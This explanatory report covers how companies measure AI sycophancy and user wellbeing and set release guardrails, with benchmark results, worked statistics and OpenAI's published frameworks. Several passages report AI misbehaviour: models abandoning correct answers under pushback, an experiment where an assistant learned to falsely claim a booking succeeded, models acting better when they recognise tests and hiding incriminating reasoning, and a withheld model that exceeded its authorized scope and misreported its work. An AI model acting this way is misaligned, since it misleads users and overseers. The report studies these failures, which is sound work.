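accuracy after pushback = (400 − 60 + 30) / 500 = 74%, down from 80%

A company needs both rates because either one alone rewards a bad model. The other rows here start from the same 400 right answers:

| Model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 15% | 30% | 74% |
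| Never changes its mind | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Always gives in | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Weighs the objection | 5% | 60% | 88% |

A model that never changes its answer has a perfect regressive rate, but it would frustrate a user who had spotted a real mistake. If objections to wrong answers point toward the right one, the gap between the two rates shows how well a model distinguishes good objections from bad ones. The gap is 15 points in the example, and zero both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that always gives in.

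Combining the rates hides this. In the example, 67% of all flips were harmful (60 of 90). A stronger model might get 480 right, abandon 48 of those answers (10%) and correct 10 of its 20 mistakes (50%). It is better on both rates, but 83% of its flips are harmful (48 of 58) because it had more right answers to lose.

With these numbers, the progressive rate is also less precise, with a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 3.5 for the regressive rate. A model that gets 95% of the questions right would have to answer 2,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers.

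Some changes in a model's answers have nothing to do with the user's objection. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which follow-ups as simple as "Are you sure?" led models to change their answers 46% of the time. To separate the two effects, a company can follow a random half of the model's answers with a neutral request to check them and the other half with an objection. If 5% of right answers change after the neutral request and 15% change after an objection, the objection accounts for about ten percentage points.

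### Opinions, advice and the graders

In the best-known opinion test, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, the model reads a user's biography and beliefs, then chooses between two positions on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. A neutral model would side with the user 50% of the time. The three small open models that Yang and colleagues tested did so 92% to 94% of the time.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) uses a looser format. A simulated user states an opinion and adds something like "Don't you agree?", and software searches the reply for words that signal agreement. OLMo 3 7B scored 12% on this test, though it sided with the user about 94% of the time in the Perez test. The Perez test allows only two answers and drops replies that don't pick one, while this one counts partial agreement as half. A company can compare two versions of its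 assistant on the same test with the same grader, but a sycophancy percentage has little meaning on its own.

Advice is harder to grade because it has no answer key. ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures "social sycophancy", meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image. It includes 3,027 requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption, and 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum where the community judged the poster to be in the wrong. A language model judges, yes or no, whether each reply validates the user emotionally, whether it avoids direct guidance, and whether it accepts the user's premise. The same grader scores replies written by people, as a baseline. The benchmark also includes 1,591 pairs of prompts that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, to catch a model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong.

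An automated grader can be badly wrong. Choi and colleagues adapted ELEPHANT to 2,400 requests for romantic advice and scored the replies both themselves and with a model. On GPT-5 Mini's first replies to prompts phrased as statements, the human raters flagged indirectness 56 percentage points more often than the automated grader did. On prompts phrased as questions, the grader flagged replies for accepting the premise 46 points more often than the human raters did. The researchers eventually used one model to grade validation and indirectness and another to grade premises.

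Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, contested or unsupported. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only when the claim needed correction and the reply didn't correct it. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

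The test prompts are less precise than the grader. A model wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to apply one kind of pressure, such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. Two other models read a sample without the labels and found the intended tactic in 76% of the messages, but considered it the main one in only 23%. A subscore for "resists flattery" built this way is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant responds to flattery in particular.

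The flag also doesn't count cases where the model disputes valid claims, so a model that disputed every claim would get a perfect score. As with pushback, the company needs a second rate that measures how often the model disputes valid claims.

### Long conversations and reliance

Testers can't tell from a single reply whether a model's behavior drifts over a conversation, so they use a second model to play the user. OpenAI introduced such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, because fixed conversations could miss problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

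OpenAI reports the share of the assistant's messages that meet its policies, which makes long conversations look safer than they are. If 3% of messages fail independently, a conversation with 20 assistant messages has a 46% chance of containing at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a company should also publish the share of whole conversations that pass.

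The largest outside test of this kind is ImpactBench, from a team led by MIT and several other universities. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, it has 809 criteria, each labeling one behavior as beneficial or harmful. A model writes three situations per criterion, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user, with a hidden goal of drawing out the bad behavior. This model raises certain points at set turns, so that every assistant faces the same critical moments, and improvises in between. A judge model then reads the whole conversation.

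Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, assistants showed the desirable behaviors 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 53.1% of the time. Some failures were gradual. One model first asked for a student's own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay.

The most striking results were for reliance, where models avoided soliciting further engagement in 1.7% of cases and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3%. With six conversations per criterion for each of ten models, those figures would be 1 and 8 out of 60. They combine results from all ten models under deliberate pressure, so they can't be used to rank one assistant against another. The 98% failure rate on soliciting engagement may also mean the criterion is too broad, since a friendly "let me know how it goes" could count. The team says several definitions are still under review.

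The majority view of an outside expert panel matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, which is fairly reassuring. The experts agreed less with each other, with chance-corrected scores of 0.12 to 0.54, so some of the criteria are contested. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supported the project, which is relevant when reading comparisons between companies.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

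OpenAI first published sycophancy scores in August 2025, in GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). On a fixed set of prompts that resembled real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. This is weaker evidence because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. Its A/B tests were a more independent check, and in their preliminary results sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

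OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's simulated conversations on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. Part of the self-harm gain may be a recovery, since GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than its predecessor on self-harm. Astra also improved on separate tests for users under 18, which require the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

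Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, though its replies are sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable when the aim is to reduce harm. Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, explicitly covered sycophancy and whether the model recognizes when it is being tested.

Google announced that Gemini 3 "shows reduced sycophancy". *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), a research log, quotes this claim without any figure and cites as support a university study that found Gemini 1.5 the least sycophantic of 11 models. That study can't show whether Gemini 3 improved, because Gemini 1.5 is three generations older. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) compared Gemini generations directly, grading 8,830 replies from eight versions of Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on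 five-point scales. Keough argues that pass-or-fail grading hides degrees of sycophancy.

These statements can't be compared because each company chose its own prompts, grader and baseline. A buyer who wants to compare assistants has to run the same test on all of them or rely on an outsider who has done so.

It's also unclear whether a bad sycophancy score would stop a release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch. Astra had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations before OpenAI's staff could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced them as part of its safeguards for a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks. The alignment tests it describes in most detail concern unauthorized actions and deceptive reports of work done. In the closest precedent for user wellbeing, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the lower self-harm score. How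 much a failure should count depends on the other evidence a company has at launch.

### Do the tests penalize good manners?

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests such as ELEPHANT confuse flattery with tact. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows willingness to engage with a view the speaker doesn't share, by acknowledging it, hedging or finding common ground. Someone who says "I can see why you like the poem, but I think it has important flaws" is being receptive while disagreeing. A grader that looks for validation and indirectness may penalize that reply.

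The team used the Reddit posts from ELEPHANT and looked only at replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. Replies with higher sycophancy scores were more receptive (r = 0.64). Then they had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict, which it did in 97.9% of cases, and the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

In a test of whether people value receptiveness, 200 participants saw pairs of replies that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive version of a human reply 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to it. Participants who agreed that the poster was wrong also preferred the receptive version. For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because those were already much more tactful than Reddit comments.

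This is good evidence that manner affects the scores, but weaker evidence that the manner helps. The participants were onlookers stating an immediate preference, the kind of signal that sycophancy tests are meant to check. Nobody measured whether a poster who received the gentler reply apologized. Isley and colleagues list this as a limitation, and accept that warmth can do harm when it obscures an important conclusion or reinforces a false belief. A gentle tone is riskier with a user who is losing touch with reality than with one who forgot a friend's birthday.

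They propose a test that ignores tone. The model judges the same conflict twice, once as the user tells it and once as a neutral third person would. If m is the share of cases in which it blames the user more in the neutral version, and l the share in which it blames the user less, then

score = ½ + (m − l) / 2

A score of 0.5 means that, on average, the model doesn't favor the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, scored 0.56, so it was more lenient toward the user 12 percentage points more often than it was harsher.

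Because the formula uses an average, opposite errors cancel out. A model that was too lenient with the user in 20% of cases and too harsh in another 20% would score a perfect 0.5. The company should report m and l separately, and repeat the neutral version to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

The test compares a model with itself, so it needs no outside verdict. This is an advantage over ELEPHANT, which uses the top Reddit comment as its verdict. Even when that comment and the model both blamed the poster, participants disagreed 27% of the time.

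The team also found that tact and deference are linked inside the models, regardless of what the tests measure. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its reply first and then revised only the manner, it became much more receptive, but the score rose only to 0.48. A company that wants a warmer assistant could use this two-step method, and should rerun its sycophancy tests after any change in tone.

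### Where sycophancy comes from

If training on users' preferences causes sycophancy, a company can fix the problem by dropping thumbs data. Yang and colleagues doubt that it's the main cause. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then on example requests and good answers (fine-tuning), and then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The researchers tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

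| Test | Text only | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up right answers (SycEval) | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Perez) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training hardly changed the average scores, and it raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's tendency to side with the user, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can verify. The researchers also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy. Fine-tuning data triggered it about as strongly as preference data did, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

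Isley's objection could apply to the ELEPHANT row. The jump at fine-tuning came mainly from validation and indirectness, which overlap with ordinary tact, so some of it may be models learning to talk politely. The SycEval row is much less open to dispute, and all three models improved on it between the text-only stage and the end of fine-tuning. However, SmolLM3 did not improve steadily. An intermediate version gave up right answers only 24.5% of the time, and fine-tuning raised the rate again to 53.4%.

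These results don't rule out users' preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may come from that earlier training. In all three preference datasets, the preferred answers also triggered the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did. The models are small, and they learned from published datasets rather than from the clicks of a live product's users, which OpenAI added to its training before the GPT-4o failure.

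Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by a different method. Human preferences for agreeable replies were weak overall in the three datasets described earlier, so the researchers looked at two other sources.

One possible source of sycophancy is the rubric that an automated judge uses in training. In one study, Claude Opus wrote rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics, 36.9% with their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite in all 20 pairs, but the researchers had picked those values from 3,602 because they seemed likely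 to cause trouble. Twenty values chosen at random gave mixed results.

Personalization, the other source, had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Real memories are patchier than these synthetic profiles, so they may have a smaller effect.

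The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Both weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because people voted for flattery, and neither tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product. A company's promise not to train on these ratings is therefore weak reassurance. It is more useful to ask whether the company tests for sycophancy after each training stage, and again with memory switched on.

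### What a passing score can miss

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI cautions readers to keep this in mind when interpreting its alignment results for Astra. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this works less well as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating.

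Sycophancy tests are often easy for models to recognize. Few real users describe their political background and then ask the model to choose between options A and B. The forum posts in ELEPHANT are public, so models have probably seen some of them in training, along with the community's verdicts. Simulated users are more natural, but experts judged 81.4% of a sample of ImpactBench's conversations realistic, and models might recognize the rest as tests. Replaying past conversations with the new model, as OpenAI does, avoids most of these clues.

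Even a long simulated conversation is short compared with months of use. A tester can paste in a history, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with conversations of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), but a synthetic history leaves out what makes people rely on an assistant, such as a habit of asking it first. ImpactBench also tests models without the memory, interface and safeguards of the finished product, any of which could improve or worsen the result.

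Training to the test is the limitation a company can do the most to reduce. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests for Astra after training had finished. In its jailbreak tests, which check whether the model can be tricked into giving dangerous help, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. A company could similarly test for sycophancy by having outsiders write new prompts for every release.

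The company should then run both the old and the new model on both the old and the fresh prompts, since the fresh ones may be harder. Suppose the old model fails 12% of the old prompts and 14% of the fresh ones, while the new model fails 4% and 12%. The failure rate has fallen by eight percentage points on the old prompts but only two on the fresh ones, so about three-quarters of the apparent improvement is specific to prompts the company has used before.

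## Combining the measures in a release decision

By the end of testing, a company may have a dozen conflicting results. For example, users may like the new version's replies more, but fewer of them may endorse those replies a month later. Clinicians may see no difference, and three-month retention won't be known for another quarter. The company is more likely to make a good release decision if it sets the decision rule before it sees the results.

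### Why a trained-on measure is a poor check

A company can use a measure as a reward signal in training, or as a guardrail metric, which stops a release if it gets worse by more than a set amount, however much the main metric improves. It can also keep the measure out of development and use it only to check the finished model.

Training on a measure makes it a worse check, because the model learns to raise the score however it can. In one experiment by Williams and Carroll, an assistant tried to book travel for simulated users, but its booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor feedback when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the weather made it a bad time to travel.

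The researchers then added standard safety examples to the training. Harmful behavior fell only a little, but the models did better on safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have had more confidence in a model that was nearly as manipulative as before. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiments used small models and simulated users, so the effect in a commercial assistant could be larger or smaller.

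*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even when a test is kept out of the training data, its results can leak into a model if developers use them to choose between saved versions or to decide when to stop training. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and a company measures delayed endorsement for each with a standard error of 0.3 points. The highest-scoring one will, on average, look about 0.46 points better than it is. Testing it again on new users removes this bias.

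According to the same paper, fresh prompts don't correct a biased grader. If the automated judge overrates long answers, it will overrate them on the new prompts too. So the clinicians who do the final check should not be the ones whose grades trained the judge.

One reasonable division would put correctness and a little approval in the reward, and use sycophancy tests and delayed endorsement as guardrails. The wellbeing panel, the long-run holdout and a sample of expert grades would not be used during development.

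### A worked decision

Suppose a candidate raises the share of thumbs-up ratings by two points. In the same A/B test, the share of users who endorse an answer weeks later changes by −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to +0.2. Before the test, the company decided to accept a loss of at most 0.5 points.

The loss isn't statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes losses twice as large as the limit, so the company hasn't shown that the candidate is safe to ship. The candidate would pass an inferiority test, which blocks a release only if the loss is significant, but it would fail a non-inferiority test, which requires the whole interval to lie above the limit.

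| Change in endorsement (95% interval) | Significant loss? | Shown to be within the limit? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) | No | Yes | Ship |
| −0.3 (−0.45 to −0.15) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule |
| −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.2) | No | No | Hold |
| −1.2 (−1.8 to −0.6) | Yes | No | Reject |

Companies differ on the second row. Spotify would advise against shipping because it also tests every success and guardrail metric for any deterioration. Airbnb has a similar check for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

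An inferiority test needs no extra users. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* accepts it as a starting point, and adds that almost all teams move to non-inferiority tests within a year. But the smaller the experiment, the more likely an inferiority test is to miss a real loss. With 1,000 answers per version and an endorsement rate of 70%, a loss of three points would pass the test about 70% of the time. Under a non-inferiority rule, a company that runs a small test can't ship.

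At the same 70% rate, the interval in the example implies about 45,000 answers per version. That was too few, because even a candidate with no effect on endorsement would have passed only 37% of the time. To give such a candidate an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 134,000 answers per version, or 2.7 million requests per version if 5% of people reply.

More data probably wouldn't get this candidate to pass. If its true effect is −0.4 points, the interval has to shrink to ±0.1, which takes about 1.6 million answers per version. The company would do better to find out what users came to regret and fix it. It may also conclude that the limit of 0.5 points, or one user in 200, was too strict, but any new limit should apply only from the next candidate on.

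### Weighted scores, fixed limits and vetoes

A company could instead use a weighted sum of the measures. In the example, the candidate wins unless endorsement is weighted more than five times as heavily as thumbs-up. A weighted score makes that trade-off explicit, lets a large gain outweigh a trivial loss, and gives every team the same target.

Social media feeds use weighted scores, and there is some evidence that adding surveys to them helps. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 that ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook added a prediction of which posts people would dislike, based on actions such as clicking the X to hide a post. "Worth your time" answers rose 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Several platforms said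 that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Those surveys asked about single posts. Broader questions give noisier results, and even a Facebook survey of 100,000 people detected no effect on general wellbeing from a major change to its ranking. If an assistant company included wellbeing in a launch score, the noise would swamp the other measures unless the weight were so small that wellbeing had no influence.

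Choosing the weights is also hard. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximize retention. Experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, while estimates from ordinary logs mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. For an assistant, choosing weights would also mean deciding how much user dependence to accept in exchange for better help, such as a better spreadsheet formula.

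Fixed limits avoid that question by ruling out the trade. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's system, which recommends shipping a change if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, and there is no sign of deterioration or of a fault in the experiment.

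A version has to pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails makes it easier for a good version to fail but not for a harmful one to pass. If one success metric and four guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a good version, and the tests are independent, the version passes all five only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% restores the overall 80%, but takes about 75% more users. A company should therefore pick only a few guardrails that matter.

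The rule also depends on which metrics count as successes. The candidate in the example has improved only in thumbs-up ratings. If the company counts only outcome metrics and delayed ratings as successes, this candidate would not qualify for release even without the guardrail.

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, attributes most of those rollbacks to guardrails, although the figure seems to include features that failed to improve their target. Spotify sells its testing software, so the post is partly marketing. Still, it shows that a large company can discard much of its work and stay in business. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a looser system, in which a failed guardrail sends the experiment to the affected teams for review. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them.

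Fixed limits have three weak spots:

- **Small losses add up.** Five updates a year that each cost 0.4 points of endorsement could each pass, given enough data, and together cost two points. The company needs a second limit on the total loss, measured against a holdout group.
- **Averages hide groups.** A small average loss can still be a large one for a few users. Cunningham and colleagues describe a YouTube change that was aimed at the 5% of viewers who saw the most "unhealthy" videos. An assistant company could set separate limits for teenagers and for the heaviest users.
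- **Teams can shop for a question.** Survey answers depend heavily on wording, and on five-point scales people rarely choose anything below 4. The company should fix the wording when it fixes the limit.

A named person with a veto can stop a release over a problem that no metric covers. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but they had no power to stop it. The person with the veto needs to be independent, because someone whose bonus depends on the launch, or who has to refuse the chief executive every ten weeks, will probably use it rarely. Vetoes based on taste are also hard to predict and hard for others to check.

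The best arrangement is probably to combine guardrails with a one-way veto. The veto holder can stop a version that passes every guardrail, but can't approve one that fails. Only someone more senior can approve a failing version, and they must give their reasons in writing. Rydberg argues that a failed guardrail should start an investigation into how large and lasting the loss is, and that guardrails "don't automate the decision". That seems right, as long as the investigation can't quietly become a way to ship the version anyway.

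### Results that arrive after launch

A company can't hold every release until delayed ratings and three-month retention data are available, but it can limit how many people have the new version at each point.

| Stage | Who has the new version | What the company checks | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Staff and testers | Sycophancy tests, expert review | Don't launch |
| Weeks 1–4 | Under 1% of users, chosen at random | Delayed endorsement, early retention | Withdraw it from the test group |
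| Months 2–3 | Everyone except a holdout group | Wellbeing panel, complaints | Roll back |
| After month 3 | Everyone except the holdout group | Retention, total loss since the holdout began | Roll back, or remove the change from later versions |

ChatGPT has more than enough users for the second stage, since 2.7 million requests would reach about one in 450 of its weekly users. That stage would have been slower than the GPT-4o rollout, which reached everyone in two days.

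OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small release that revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built for long tasks. After finding the failures, it paused access, wrote new tests based on them, added monitoring of whole task runs, and then restored limited access. The failures were unwanted actions, which someone can spot in a log. A short pilot would be much less likely to reveal dependence, which develops over weeks and leaves no single event to notice.

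Rolling back gets harder with time. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore a version it had just replaced. After three months, users are accustomed to the new version, businesses may have built on it, and the next version may have replaced it. The rollback rule should therefore name the version to return to, the person responsible and a deadline, and the company has to keep the old model ready to run. If the next version has shipped, the company can test removing the suspect change for a random group of users.

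The company also has to avoid checking the results every day and acting on the first bad one. If it makes ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, it will find a "significant" difference between identical versions about 19% of the time. Sequential testing allows repeated checks while keeping false alarms at the intended rate.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI has promised to let behavior problems block a launch, but its published release rules mostly cover other risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) appeared nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. The framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Growing reliance on a chatbot would probably fail the last condition. According to the post, OpenAI will handle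 persuasion outside the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, does include "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no severity tiers like those for cyberattacks, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Neither document sets a limit for sycophancy, emotional reliance or a decline in users' wellbeing.

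Even where limits exist, executives can overrule the people who apply them. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't rise.

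In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", on which the model had improved. OpenAI evidently did not let that improvement offset the failure, which is how a guardrail should work. But Jain gave no scores or limit, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The failure also concerned how an agent carries out tasks, not users' wellbeing.

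### How an outsider can check

To be useful, a published limit should name the measure, the group of users, the length of the test, the largest acceptable loss and the confidence required. For example, a limit might read, "Endorsement after four weeks, among adults, may not fall by more than 0.5 points, with 95% confidence." The company could file this with a third party before each test to prove that it didn't change the limit afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, adds questions about the tests, such as how developers protect and refresh held-out items, who has access to them, and what rules cover changes made after a pilot.

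Outsiders also need a record of which candidates the company blocked. If one candidate in five should fail, a company that tested ten would have about an 11% chance of finding none. A long run without a block suggests that the limits are loose or that nobody enforces them. The record has to include every version that reached live users, because a company that tests several candidates and ships its favorite could otherwise call the rest experiments and report no failures.

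The share of tests that count as informative also depends on the definition. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of experiments in its two busiest divisions produce a winner, while about 64% give a result clear enough to act on. Spotify counts each restart of a failed test separately, which lowers the second figure. It also counts a neutral result as informative only if the test was large enough for every metric. An assistant company that dropped that condition could report many passes from tests too small to detect an effect.

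Giving independent evaluators access would settle most of the remaining doubts. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. thezvi welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

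Apollo's terms with OpenAI would suit an audit of product metrics. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

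These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An auditor of release decisions would need different records, including the random assignment of users to versions, the raw survey answers and response rates, the log of candidates, and any written overrides. With those, the auditor could recompute the interval in the worked example and check whether the company released the version despite the result.

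Outsiders without access can still rerun sycophancy tests on each public version and survey users about regret, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes for recommendation systems. The survey can reveal a problem but can't tie it to a particular release, because only the company can assign users to versions at random.

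## Which measures pay for themselves

A company will keep paying for a measure if the results help it earn more or avoid losses. Whether the results do so depends on who pays for the assistant and what they can see. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's income should grow with the value its models deliver. In practice, each source of income rewards something slightly different.

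| Income | Who pays | What the payer can see | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The user | Their own experience | Renewals |
| Payment by usage | A developer or business | The bill, and results if they track them | Volume, unless the customer tracks results |
| Enterprise contract | An employer | Usage reports and staff opinions | Whatever the reports count |
| Payment per result | The business that deploys the agent | Closed cases and repeat contacts | Results as the contract defines them |
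| Advertising | The advertiser | Views, clicks and sales | Clicks, sales and replies with room for an ad |

### Subscriptions, usage fees and contracts

OpenAI argued in August 2025 that people ChatGPT really helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". Renewals are better evidence of value than free visits because users pay for them. A flat fee also gives the company little reason to prolong conversations. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company 2 cents to answer. The company makes $16 on someone who sends 200 messages a month and nothing on someone who sends 1,000. But subscribers who forget to cancel are the most profitable, so a company should count renewals by inactive users separately.

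Renewals also leave out most users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. A company that depends on subscription revenue has little financial reason to find out whether its answers help people who will never upgrade.

Businesses that build on a model usually pay for the amount of text it processes. Suppose model A finishes a task on 60% of attempts at 10 cents each, and model B on 80% of attempts at 12 cents. If customers retry until the task is done, 1,000 finished tasks cost about $167 with A and $150 with B. A customer who tracks cost per finished task will choose B. The seller earns less per task from B, and earns more overall only if customers bring at least 11% more tasks. That may well happen, but it depends on customers tracking that cost.

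Friar says that spending by these customers grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". That claim poorly fits the software company that He and colleagues studied, where spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold while merged work per developer roughly doubled. Some of the extra spending probably bought things that a count of pull requests leaves out, such as larger changes and automated reviews, but the company paid for its usage whether or not it got them.

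The person who signs an enterprise contract often isn't the person who uses the assistant. An employer can run a pilot, compare teams and refuse to renew, which makes it a more demanding customer than most individuals. But it can also be satisfied with a number on a dashboard, as the chief of technology at He's company was when he set a target for merged pull requests. The supplier then has good reason to improve that number and much less reason to ask whether employees are learning or losing skills.

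Payment per result comes closest to making measurement pay for itself, because the seller has to count results to bill for them and the client has a reason to check the count. Friar expects this kind of pricing to spread as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery. It won't work where there is no result to bill for, as with advice about a marriage.

### How OpenAI sells ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the US on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free tier and its cheapest subscription, Go. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had set out five principles the month before:

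- Ads support the company's mission by paying for wider access.
- Ads don't influence answers.
- Conversations stay private from advertisers.
- Users can turn off personalization and always have a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching an annualized $1 billion in revenue by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* calculates that this was about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue and cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that 26% of ChatGPT's responses carry an ad. In April, OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion a year in ad revenue by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

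A language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes search queries to find suitable ads. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the orchestrator evaluates value to the user before value to the advertiser, and that it runs apart from the model that writes the answer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* notes that the system shows no ad if nothing suits, which OpenAI's engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

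The remaining ads go to an auction based on price and relevance. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one shoe company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $4 with a relevance of 0.8, the second wins by 3.2 to 2.0 and pays $2.50. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but its ads lead told AdExchanger that the selection uses predicted sales and predicted clicks, which are a form of immediate approval.

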